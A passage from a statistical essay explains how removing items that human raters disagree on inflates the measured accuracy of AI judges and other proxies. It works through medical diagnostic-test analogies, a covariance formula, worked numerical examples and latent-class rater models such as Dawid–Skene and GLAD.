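| Roche S | 0.97 → 1.00 | 97.2 → 99.5 | 99.7 → 100.0 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 96.9 → 99.7 | 99.7 → 100.0 |
| Roche N | 0.94 → 1.00 | 93.9 → 100.0 | 99.7 → 99.9 | 0.94 → 1.00 | 96.3 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 100.0 |
| YHLO | 0.86 → 0.96 | 85.3 → 95.9 | 99.4 → 99.5 | 0.85 → 0.95 | 93.5 → 94.9 | 98.6 → 99.6 |
| ELISA, IgG | 0.89 → 0.97 | 89.2 → 98.2 | 98.9 → 99.1 | 0.88 → 0.97 | 88.8 → 91.5 | 99.0 → 99.8 |
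| ELISA, all three | 0.87 → 0.92 | 92.2 → 99.1 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 63.4 → 64.8 | 99.2 → 99.9 |
| ELISA, IgM | 0.11 → 0.20 | 10.4 → 16.5 | 99.3 → 99.4 | 0.10 → 0.16 | 58.3 → 73.4 | 92.2 → 92.7 |
| ELISA, IgA | 0.23 → 0.33 | 24.5 → 32.1 | 96.7 → 96.3 | 0.21 → 0.28 | 40.8 → 44.7 | 93.2 → 93.8 |

Sensitivity rose for every test, by 2 to 11 percentage points. The YHLO test gained the most, with its confidence interval moving from 81–89% to 92–98%. Specificity changed by less than half a percentage point and fell very slightly for two tests, although Einhauser and colleagues describe both measures as inflated for every test. Most tests had almost no room to improve on specificity. The combined ELISA had room, with 5% false positives, but did not improve, so its false positives were probably no more common among the borderline samples than among the clear ones.

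Removing the borderline samples also erased a difference between tests. On all samples, Roche S had a sensitivity 3.3 points higher than Roche N. On the clear samples, Roche N's sensitivity was half a point higher, well within the margin of error. A laboratory comparing the two only on clear samples would have had no reason to prefer Roche S.

The results on clear samples were mostly close to the manufacturers' figures, as one would expect if the manufacturers had validated their tests on easy cases. An exception was YHLO, whose stated specificity of 96.3% was lower than both figures in the study.

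Part of the rise in sensitivity may have come from removing errors in the reference standard. A small measurement error can put a sample with a value near 20 on the wrong side of the cutoff, so that a correct antibody test result counts as wrong. Removing borderline samples removes both these errors and the cases that are hard for the antibody tests, and the study can't separate the two effects.

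### When the test gives no clear result

Sometimes the test under study is what fails to give an answer. CT angiography, an X-ray scan of the heart's arteries, can be unreadable where the artery walls contain calcium. Researchers who leave such scans out use the usual table with two rows. A 3-by-2 table keeps them in a row of their own, as in this invented example:

| Scan | Narrowed artery | No narrowed artery |
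|---|---|---|
| Positive | 85 | 10 |
| Negative | 5 | 75 |
| Unclear | 10 | 15 |

Without the unclear scans, sensitivity is 85 out of 90, or 94%, and specificity is 75 out of 85, or 88%. The intention-to-diagnose approach counts every unclear scan as an error, a false negative if the patient has a narrowed artery and a false positive if not. Sensitivity then falls to 85% and specificity to 75%.

*Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013), a thesis based on a 2012 paper with Schlattmann and Dewey, applied both methods to published studies of these scans. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients, reported enough detail for both. Pooled sensitivity was 98.2% (interval 96.7 to 99.1) when unclear scans were left out and 92.7% (88.5 to 95.3) with the 3-by-2 table. With the table, the positive likelihood ratio fell from 9.1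 to 4.4 and the negative one rose from 0.02 to 0.09, so both positive and negative scans were less informative than in the usual analysis. The area under the curve, which summarizes performance across possible cutoffs and is 1 for a perfect test, fell from 0.99 to 0.93.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, reanalysed the same 26 studies with four ways of treating the unclear scans:

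| Unclear scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues argue that leaving out unclear results can be the right choice. If a laboratory accidentally contaminates some urine samples and discards them, the remaining samples still give an unbiased estimate of the test's accuracy, because the accident has nothing to do with what the test would have shown. The same holds if unclear results are more common among healthy people than among sick ones, as long as, within each group, they are no more common among people the test would have misclassified. In simulations with a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%, where a tenth of results were missing in this way, leaving them out gave almost exactly the true values. Counting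 them as errors gave a sensitivity of about 61% and a specificity of about 79%.

The simulations were built on the assumption that the missing results were harmless, so they cannot be used to test whether that is true of real scans. It may not be, since a radiologist who had to give a verdict on a calcified artery would probably make more mistakes than usual. The two methods also measure different things. Leaving out unclear scans estimates how often the test is right when it gives a result, while counting them as errors estimates how often a patient who has the scan gets a correct result.

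The difference is large when many results are unclear. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of candidates for heart valve replacement, 78 of 285 arteries were unreadable. Including them lowered accuracy from 87% to 66% and positive predictive value from 56% to 27%. The negative predictive value stayed at 95%, which suggests that the researchers counted the unreadable arteries as positive. Researchers have also used the intention-to-diagnose approach since the original paper, for example in *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a meta-analysis of patients with chest pain.

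### How well the comparison fits AI judges

An AI judge corresponds to the diagnostic test, and the reference label to the reference standard. Dropping contested items is like removing the 241 borderline blood samples, because in both cases the reference is unclear. Dropping pairs the judge calls a tie is like leaving out unreadable scans.

*Validation of Soft Classification Models using Partial Class Memberships* (Beleites, Salzer and Sergo, 2013) is especially close to the AI case because its reference labels also rest on human judgment. It is about validating software that grades brain tumour tissue from the way the tissue scatters light. Pathologists could not assign some of the tissue to a single grade. Researchers commonly exclude such cases, which here would have removed 27 of the 80 patients and 46% of the measurements. Beleites and colleagues object that "throwing away all difficult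 cases creates an easy problem". Surgeons also most needed help with these cases, because they wanted the software to show them where a tumour ends.

The researchers kept the unclear tissue by giving it partial labels. Suppose that half the cells at one spot are cancerous and the software reports that 80% are. At best, the cells it flags include all the cancerous ones, for a sensitivity of 100%. At worst, they include every healthy cell and only three-fifths of the cancerous ones, for a sensitivity of 60%. Uncertainty in the label therefore produces a range of possible scores. The method could work for an AI judge if the partial label reflected real uncertainty about the answer, but a 60–40 vote can also come from two groups with firm and opposite standards.

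The comparison with unreadable scans fits less well. A tie is often the correct verdict on two chatbot answers, but an unclear scan is never the correct diagnosis, because a patient either has a narrowed artery or does not. Counting every tie as an error would penalize a judge for recognizing that two answers are equally good. Pavlou and colleagues recommend a 3-by-3 table when the reference standard can be unclear too. The reference standard was unclear in only 0.1% of cases in the CT studies, but people and judges both regularly call ties when comparing chatbot answers, so a 3-by-3 table would be the natural choice there. It would show separately how often the judge called a tie when people did, and how often it did so when people had a preference.

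Another difficulty is that the same votes often decide both whether an item stays in the validation set and what its label is. Unanimous items may be easier for the judge, but their labels are also more likely to be right. Imagine a judge that gives the correct one of two answers 90% of the time, on contested and unanimous items alike. Suppose that the majority label is correct on 80% of contested items and 98% of unanimous ones, and that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters'. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

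contested items: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74%

unanimous items: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88%

Measured agreement is 14 points higher on the unanimous items, although the judge is no more accurate on them. Here filtering brings the measured figure closer to the true 90%. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the raters, filtering moves it further away, because an item that every rater gets wrong passes the filter and the judge's matching answer counts as correct. Pavlou and colleagues describe both effects for medical tests, where unrelated errors in the reference standard lower a test's measured accuracy and shared errors raise it.

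These differences make the medical figures a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI validation. The threefold increase that Lijmer and colleagues found came from studies that recruited sick and healthy participants separately, which can bring in healthy volunteers whom no doctor would have tested. An agreement filter cannot add easy cases like these, because it only removes items. The antibody study is a better match, but it kept 72% of its samples, while He and colleagues found unanimity rates of 8.5% to 64% in software engineering datasets. The assay's cutoff also gave every borderline sample a definite status, which an indeterminate item lacks. Within the antibody study, all the tests were run on the same samples with the same filter, yet sensitivity rose by 2 points for one test and 11 for another, so a correction worked out for one judge might not suit another.

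## How removing contested items raises measured accuracy

An agreement filter raises a proxy's measured accuracy when the proxy is right more often on items people agree on than on items they dispute, because the filter then discards a larger share of the proxy's errors than of its correct answers. For items that have a correct answer, a short formula gives the size of the increase. It also shows how the same filter can raise measured accuracy much more for some proxies than for others, as happened with the antibody tests.

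### The covariance formula

Let q(x) be the probability that the proxy is right on item x, and s(x) the probability that the item passes the filter. Both are probabilities because a model may answer differently on another run, and another panel of raters might split where the first one agreed. Let E denote the average over all the items the proxy is meant to handle. The proxy's accuracy on all items is E(q), and the retained share is E(s).

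Assume that, on any given item, the proxy's being right and the item's surviving are independent events. The chance of both is then q(x) × s(x), so

accuracy on retained items = E(qs) / E(s)

Subtracting the accuracy on all items gives the inflation:

E(qs) / E(s) − E(q) = [E(qs) − E(q)E(s)] / E(s) = Cov(q, s) / E(s)

The covariance, Cov(q, s), is positive if the proxy tends to do better on items that are more likely to survive, and negative if it tends to do worse. Because the covariance is divided by the retained share, the same covariance causes more inflation when fewer items survive. The inflation also equals the discarded share multiplied by the gap in accuracy between retained and discarded items. If a filter discards a fifth of the items and the proxy is 20 points less accurate on those than on the rest, the inflation is 4 points.

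Survey statisticians use the same formula for the difference between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population. Meng (2018) derives it in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. The only information about selection it requires is whether each individual is in the sample, and it is exact regardless of how they were selected. The same holds for a finished validation if someone records, for every item, whether the proxy was right and whether the filter kept it.

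The independence assumption matters only when working with probabilities. It fails if the proxy's own answer affects which items are kept. For example, if a developer counted an AI judge as one of the raters who must agree, the judge would match the human raters on every retained item, so measured agreement would be 100% however bad the judge was.

### An example with easy and hard items

Imagine a task with two possible answers, one of them correct. The raters and the proxy make their errors independently, at rates that depend only on whether the item is easy or hard:

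| | Share of items | Each rater right | Proxy right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 97% | 95% |
| Hard | 30% | 65% | 60% |

The proxy's accuracy on all items is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 84.5%.

Now suppose that three raters label each item and the filter keeps only unanimous ones. Three raters are unanimous when all are right or all are wrong:

easy items: 0.97³ + 0.03³ = 0.9127

hard items: 0.65³ + 0.35³ = 0.3175

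The retained share is 0.70 × 0.9127 + 0.30 × 0.3175 = 73.4%. Easy items make up 63.9 points of that and hard items 9.5, so hard items fall from 30% of the set to 13%. The accuracy on retained items is

(0.639 × 0.95 + 0.095 × 0.60) / 0.734 = 90.5%

The inflation is therefore 6.0 points. The covariance formula gives the same answer. With two kinds of item, the covariance is the product of their shares, the difference in the proxy's accuracy between them, and the difference in their chance of survival: 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.595 = 0.0437. Dividing by 0.734 gives 0.060.

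A larger panel makes unanimity a stricter requirement:

| Filter | Retained share | Hard items among retained | Accuracy on retained | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% | 84.5% | 0 |
| 2 raters unanimous | 82.3% | 20% | 88.0% | 3.5 points |
| 3 raters unanimous | 73.4% | 13% | 90.5% | 6.0 points |
| 5 raters unanimous | 63.7% | 6% | 93.0% | 8.5 points |

Adding raters normally improves a validation, but under a unanimity rule it also removes more of the hard items. With a very large panel, almost no hard items would remain, and measured accuracy would approach the 95% that the proxy scores on easy items. Even the mildest of these rules, agreement between two people, adds 3.5 points. Medical researchers still use that rule. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* compared each reader with the agreement of two other readers and excluded cases on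 which those two disagreed, because such cases could not be given a valid label.

Collecting more items does not reduce the inflation. In the three-rater example, the error stays at 6.0 points however many items the researchers add, which is about the standard error of a random sample of 37 correctly labeled items. Meng describes a similar problem in a survey from the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005, but at that level 2.3 million responses would estimate Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400 voters.

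In this example, the correlation between the proxy being right and the raters being unanimous is 0.27. The language model RoBERTa had the same correlation in *Automatically Classifying Kano Model Factors in App Reviews* (2023), where it was right on 77.5% of the reviews that raters had initially labelled the same way and 43.7% of the others. Some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the final labels. If 15% of reviews were contested, discarding them would add about 5 points to its accuracy. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found a similar drop on contested items for classifiers of offensive language and warned that systems can score well simply because a test set lacks challenging examples.

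The effect also occurs when items range in difficulty, as real ones do, rather than falling into just two kinds. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 cases whose difficulty varied continuously. Cases were harder the closer they lay to the boundary between the model's two predictions. The model's true accuracy was 75%. Its measured accuracy was 85% when easy cases were more likely to enter the test set and 63% when hard ones were. When cases were selected by coin toss, measured accuracy stayed at 75%.

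### The effect of wrong labels

Filtering also removes many wrong reference labels, which partly justifies the practice. These are the figures for the example with three raters, using the majority vote as the label where the raters split:

| | All items | Unanimous items |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 91.4% | 98.2% |
| Proxy's accuracy | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Measured agreement | 82.6% | 90.1% |

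Measured agreement on all items is 1.9 points below the proxy's true accuracy on them. If a label is right with probability L and the proxy with probability q, and their errors are independent, the two match with probability qL + (1 − q)(1 − L). That is lower than q by

(1 − L)(2q − 1)

On hard items the majority label is right 71.8% of the time, so wrong labels cause a shortfall of 0.282 × 0.20, or 5.6 points. On easy items the shortfall is only 0.2 points.

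The proxy's measured accuracy is 82.6% with contested items included and 90.1% with them removed. Its true accuracy on all items is 84.5%, so the first figure is 1.9 points too low and the second is 5.6 points too high. Of the 7.5-point difference between the measured figures, 6.0 points come from removing hard items and 1.5 from cleaner labels.

These results depend on the proxy and the raters making mistakes independently. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive formulas for medical tests in which shared errors can raise measured accuracy more than independent errors lower it. Shared errors are likely when the test and the reference both miss mild cases. When the two detect different groups of patients, their errors can instead be negatively related, which lowers the test's measured accuracy further.

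To see the effect of shared errors, suppose that half of the hard items are misleading, so that each rater is right on 40% of them and the proxy on 20%. On the other half, each rater is right 90% of the time and the proxy is always right. Average accuracy on hard items is still 65% for each rater and 60% for the proxy, and the proxy's true accuracy across all items is still 84.5%. But measured agreement is now 89.7% on all items and 94.1% on unanimous ones. Both figures overstate the proxy's accuracy, and filtering makes the error larger.

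Researchers can try to correct for wrong labels instead of filtering them out. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive a correction for AI judges that works if the raters' error rates are known and the judge's errors are independent of theirs. For two equally common answers and labels that are equally reliable for both, it amounts to

accuracy = (measured agreement + L − 1) / (2L − 1)

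In the original example, this correction recovers the proxy's 60% accuracy on the hard items. But when applied to all items at once, with L at 91.4%, it gives 89.5%, which is 5 points too high. The proxy and the raters both do worse on hard items, so their errors are correlated when easy and hard items are pooled. A correction that ignores difficulty can therefore overstate a proxy's accuracy almost as much as filtering does.

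Another method is to re-check only the items where the proxy and the label disagree, which medical researchers call discrepant analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration and other critics object to it, although Subtil and colleagues find that it does better than the alternatives in some situations. In the original example, perfect re-checking would correct every wrong label that the proxy had contradicted. It would miss the wrong labels that the proxy had matched, and those matches would still count as correct. Measured agreement would rise from 82.6%, which underestimates the proxy's accuracy, to 87.9%, which overestimates it by a larger margin.

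### When filtering does not raise accuracy

Removing contested items inflates measured accuracy only if the proxy is less accurate on the items that are more likely to be removed. If raters disagree only through random slips, every item is equally likely to be removed and there is no inflation. There is also none if the proxy is equally accurate on items that divide people and items that don't. If it is more accurate on the items that divide people, filtering lowers its measured accuracy.

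The table compares the proxy from the original example with two others that have the same accuracy on all items. The raters are the same three as before.

| | Better on easy items | Equally good on both | Better on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on easy items | 95% | 84.5% | 80% |
| Right on hard items | 60% | 84.5% | 95% |
| Accuracy, all items | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy, unanimous items | 90.5% | 84.5% | 81.9% |
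| Measured agreement, all items | 82.6% | 78.5% | 76.8% |
| Measured agreement, unanimous items | 90.1% | 83.3% | 80.4% |

A developer who compared the three proxies on unanimous items would choose the first because it scores much higher, although all three are right equally often. Scoring all items against majority labels produces the same order with smaller gaps, because the labels are wrong on so many hard items that a proxy's correct answers to them are often marked wrong.

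For the proxy that is better on hard items, the filter lowers accuracy by 2.6 points but raises measured agreement by 3.6 points. Comparing measured agreement before and after filtering can therefore be misleading even about the direction of the inflation. For the proxy that is equally good on hard and easy items, measured agreement after filtering is the better estimate of accuracy.

An AI judge may well be better than people on some contested items. A model that knows number theory would do better than most raters on the generators question that divided them. On other items, people and AI judges might simply struggle with different things. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for such differences in the SummEval summaries by comparing two panels, the eight human raters and 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each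 panel, they fitted a statistical model that predicts a rating from the summary's overall quality, the strictness of the rater and the criterion. They counted a summary as hard to rate on a criterion if the panel's ratings were far from the predictions.

Difficulty for people and difficulty for the AI models were only weakly correlated, at 0.145 across 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion. For consistency, which concerns whether a summary matches the facts in the article, more summaries were hard for the models (74.7%) than for people (50.8%), but for coherence fewer were (34.8% against 57.3%). The correlation was no stronger when Cong and colleagues used only the three experts and the seven largest models.

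On such a task, filtering by human disagreement would remove many coherence ratings that were fairly easy for the models and keep many consistency ratings that were hard for them. This suggests that filtering would inflate measured accuracy only a little, or even lower it on some criteria. But hardness here measures how far ratings scatter around a prediction, not how often they are wrong, and different items might be hard for more capable judges.

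Accuracy can also look too low when a proxy's success removes the easy cases from the data used to test it. Corbin and colleagues simulated a hospital system that advises doctors not to order a blood test when a model can predict the result confidently. Doctors still order the tests that are hard to predict, so the model appears to get worse when it is monitored on new results. In the simulations, the area under the curve fell by up to 20% even though the model had not changed.

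A filter can distort one measure without affecting another. Corbin and colleagues simulated a test set that positive cases were twice as likely as negative ones to enter. Accuracy stayed at 75%, because the model was equally good on both, but positive predictive value rose from 75% to 86%. Agreement filters can favour one answer in this way. In the retinal study's analysis of whole images, an image counted as diseased if both readers agreed on at least one of three diseases, but as healthy only if they agreed that all three were absent. The rule for healthy images was stricter, so the filter may have removed more of them.

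### Limits when nothing is known about the discarded items

Someone who reads only a filtered result can still work out how low or high the proxy's accuracy on all items could be. In the original example with three raters, the published figures would be 90.1% agreement and a retained share of 73.4%. If the unanimous labels are correct, the proxy was right on retained items that make up 66% of the whole set. It could have been wrong on all the discarded items, which make up another 27%, or right on all of them. Its accuracy on all items therefore lies between 66% and 93%. In general, with A for the accuracy on retained items and f for the retained share,

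A × f ≤ accuracy on all items ≤ A × f + (1 − f)

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, presents the same limits for surveys and medical studies with missing outcomes. The distance between the limits equals the missing share. Unlike a confidence interval, they do not narrow as the sample grows. In the example, allowing for wrong unanimous labels, which affect 1.3% of all items, widens the limits slightly, to 65% and 94%.

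Most researchers avoid such wide limits by assuming that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible except in an ideal randomized experiment. For an agreement filter, it would mean that the proxy is as accurate on contested items as on unanimous ones, which is in doubt.

Random selection makes the assumption safe, so how researchers choose the items to leave out matters much more than the proportion they leave out. Choi and colleagues tested a way to estimate a model's accuracy on 8,000 exam questions by checking only 200 answers, drawn at random within bands of the model's stated confidence. For GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.5%, the typical error was about 2.5 points. Without the random draw, the limits would have been more than 97 points apart, because 97.5% of the answers were unchecked.

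The usual objection to worst-case limits is that they are too wide to be useful. Manski notes that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a related approach in 1954 and later dismissed it for this reason. Manski instead adds assumptions one at a time, since stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions. In the example, assuming that the proxy does at least as well as a coin toss on the discarded items seems reasonable and raises the lower limit from 66% to 79%. Assuming that it does no better on them than on the retained items lowers the upper limit from 93% to 90%. The true figure of 84.5% is within this narrower range, but the second assumption would be wrong for a proxy that is better on hard items.

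When only a small share of items is retained, even assumptions like these leave a wide range of possible accuracies. He and colleagues found that raters were unanimous on only 8.5% of code-change messages for one criterion. A judge that matched all of those unanimous ratings could have an accuracy anywhere from 8.5% to 100% across all the messages. Narrowing that range much further requires estimating how hard the discarded items are, and the pattern of the raters' votes can help with that.

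## Estimating the inflation with latent-class rater models

A latent-class model treats the correct answer to each item as hidden and estimates, from the votes alone, how often each rater gets it wrong. Adding an AI proxy as another rater lets the model estimate the proxy's accuracy on all items, including contested ones, but this estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions about mistakes that raters share.

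### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known model of this kind comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were concerned with errors in patient records. Each item belongs to one true class, and a share π_k of all items belongs to class k. Each rater j has an error table, whose entry θ_jkl is the probability that the rater answers l when the true class is k. Once the true class is fixed, the raters answer independently of one another. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the likelihood, the probability of all the observed votes, as

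L = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_jk,y(i,j)

where y(i,j) is rater j's answer on item i. For each possible true class, the formula multiplies the share of that class by the probability of each rater's answer. It then adds up the classes, because the true one is unknown, and multiplies the results for all items. Fitting the model means finding the shares and error tables that make L as large as possible.

Dawid and Skene do this by alternating between two steps, which a tiny invented data set can illustrate. Three raters answer yes or no to six items:

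| Item | A | B | C | Share of yes votes | Probability of yes after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | no | no | no | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | no | no | yes | 33% | 11% |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 33% | 22% |

The procedure starts by treating the share of yes votes as the probability that the true answer is yes. These probabilities add up to 3.33 expected yes items out of six, or 56%. Next come the error tables. Rater A answered yes on items 1 to 3, which account for 2.67 of the 3.33 expected yes items, so A's estimated rate of recognizing a true yes is 2.67/3.33 = 80%. The same calculation gives these rates:

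| Rater | Answers yes to a true yes | Answers no to a true no |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 87.5% |
| B | 90% | 62.5% |
| C | 70% | 75% |

The other step uses these tables to update the probabilities. On item 3, A and B answered yes and C answered no:

if the true answer is yes: 0.556 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.120

if the true answer is no: 0.444 × 0.125 × 0.375 × 0.75 = 0.016

The probability of yes is therefore 0.120/0.136, or 88%. Items 5 and 6 each have one yes vote, but item 5 is less likely to be a yes because B, who rarely answers no when the true answer is yes, answered no to it.

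The new probabilities give new error tables, which give new probabilities in turn, until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". In this example, the final estimate is that A never makes a mistake, which six items are too few to establish. The software by Pullin and colleagues guards against such results by adding a weak prior, equivalent to about eight earlier ratings of which 60% were correct.

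### Recovering error rates without the truth

It may seem odd that votes alone can show how often people are wrong. The reason is easiest to see when each rater is equally reliable on both answers. If raters 1 and 2 are right with probabilities r₁ and r₂ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a₁₂ = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1)

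Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. The solution for rater 1 is

(2r₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

For example, if every pair of raters agrees on 82% of items, each rater is right on 90%. Pepe and Janes (2007) derive the general version for three medical tests in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, and warn that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent.

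Two raters are not enough, because they give one equation for two unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that a second population can substitute for a third test. Two yes-or-no tests produce four combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so each population gives three independent numbers. Two populations give six, which matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. The method works if those shares differ, if each test has the same error rates in both populations, and if the tests' errors are independent.

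Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. These rates agree well with the estimates, though the patients came from the same sanatorium study.

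The conditions are harder to meet than this success suggests. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their example used two skin tests. A developer could apply the method to two batches of chatbot answers, one with a larger share of harmful answers than the other. The judge and the human rater would each need to have the same error rates on both batches, but error rates can differ between populations, as the cervical smear test's did.

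Every solution also has a mirror image that fits equally well, in which all the true classes are swapped and good raters become bad ones. Researchers choose between the two by assuming that the raters do better than chance, but this assumption is wrong for items that mislead most people.

### Adding difficulty to the model

The Dawid–Skene model cannot detect the effect of agreement filters on accuracy, because it assumes that errors are independent given the true class. Under that assumption, neither the raters' votes nor their agreement carries any information about whether the proxy is right among items of one class. Within each class, the covariance between the proxy's accuracy and whether an item passes the filter is therefore zero. Filtering can still change the mix of classes, but if the two classes are balanced and errors are equally common in both, the estimated inflation is zero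 regardless of the data.

Differences in item difficulty break the assumption of independent errors. In the 70/30 example, where 30% of items are hard for both the raters and the proxy, each rater is wrong on 12.6% of items. If errors were independent, two given raters would both be wrong on 1.6% of items. They are both wrong on 3.7% because their mistakes are concentrated on the hard items.

GLAD, a model from 2009, gives each item a difficulty. In it, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, make the probability of a correct label depend on the rater's ability α and on a number β that is large for easy items:

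P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

As β approaches zero, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%. A rater with an ability of 1 is right 97% of the time on easy items with a β of 3.48, and 65% of the time on hard items with a β of 0.62.

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half of them hard. All the simulated raters labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. (The paper reports 50 raters, with 25 good raters for every bad one, but the majority vote could only have done so badly if that ratio was reversed.) Online workers also sorted 160 real photographs of smiles into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. GLAD matched expert labels on 78% of these images, compared with 72% for the majority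 vote.

GLAD has the opposite flaw to Dawid–Skene when used to estimate inflation. It assumes that every rater with positive ability, including any proxy that beats chance, becomes less accurate as β falls. Its estimate of inflation for such a proxy is therefore always positive, even if the proxy is actually more accurate on the items that divide people. GLAD also cannot represent misleading items, on which most raters do worse than chance.

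Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996), in *Random Effects Models in Latent Class Analysis for Evaluating Accuracy of Diagnostic-Tests*, offer a more flexible approach. Each item gets a hidden number γ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For items whose true answer is yes, rater j answers yes with probability

Φ(a_j + b_j γ)

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. Items whose true answer is no have their own values of a and b. The value of a sets the rater's general accuracy, and b sets how strongly it varies from item to item. A rater with a = 1.5 and b = 1 recognizes a typical yes item 93% of the time, an item with γ = −1 only 69% of the time, and 86% of yes items on average. If b is zero for everyone, the errors are independent again, as in Dawid–Skene.

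Because each rater has a separate b, the model allows the proxy's accuracy to stay constant as γ varies, or to improve on items that people find hard. The data can then, at least in principle, determine the sign of the inflation.

### Checking the proxy on split items

Human votes alone may not show whether difficulty varies at all. Suppose that the two answers in the 70/30 example are equally common and that errors are equally likely in both directions. Three raters then produce unanimous votes on 73.4% of items, with the remaining 26.6% divided equally among the six possible 2–1 patterns. Three raters who are each right on 90.2% of *every* kind of item produce exactly the same pattern, since

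0.902³ + 0.098³ = 0.734

No number of additional items would distinguish the two situations, but a 2–1 majority is right 90% of the time under equal difficulty and 72% of the time under the mixture.

The proxy's answers provide the missing evidence. It matches 90.1% of the unanimous labels, which under equal difficulty implies an accuracy of 90.2%. That figure should then hold on the split items too, so the proxy should match the majority on

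0.902 × 0.902 + 0.098 × 0.098 = 82%

of them. Under the mixture, 77% of the split items are hard. The proxy matches the majority on 53% of those and on 92% of the easy ones, or 62% overall.

| | Equal difficulty | 70/30 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Raters unanimous | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| Proxy matches unanimous label | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Proxy matches 2–1 majority | 82% | 62% |

A validation with 1,000 items would have about 266 split items, enough to measure the last figure with a standard error of 3 points. But the check requires these split items, which an agreement filter discards. A researcher who kept only the unanimous items would see 90.1% in either case.

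Low agreement with the majority on split items does not prove that filtering inflated the proxy's accuracy. Suppose a proxy is right on 84.5% of both easy and hard items, so filtering causes no inflation. A model that assumes all items are equally difficult predicts that the proxy will match 77% of the 2–1 majorities, but under the mixture it matches only 65%, because so many of those majorities are wrong. The check can therefore show that the equal-difficulty model is wrong, but not whether the mismatches are the proxy's errors or the human majority's.

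### When several models fit the same data

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, raise the main objection to these methods. They show that a wrong assumption about how errors depend on one another biases the estimated accuracies, and that with few tests, the usual comparisons of fit may not reveal which assumption is wrong. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and most validations of AI judges have only three to five human raters.

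The 70/30 example shows how serious this can be, even when researchers keep every vote. Suppose instead that the raters guess on a quarter of the items and are right half the time. On the other three-quarters, each rater is right 96.4% of the time and the proxy 93.8%. The majority label on the guessed items is random, so the proxy matches it half the time no matter how good the proxy is. The votes therefore look the same whether the proxy is also guessing on these items or is always right.

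| | 70/30 mixture | Guesswork items, proxy guesses too | Guesswork items, proxy always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters unanimous | 73.4% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| Proxy matches unanimous label | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Proxy matches 2–1 majority | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Proxy's accuracy, all items | 84.5% | 82.9% | 95.4% |
| Proxy's accuracy, unanimous items | 90.5% | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| Inflation | 6.0 points | 7.2 points | −1.0 points |

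All three fit the observed votes perfectly, but the proxy accuracies they imply differ by more than 12 points, and the inflation differs in sign.

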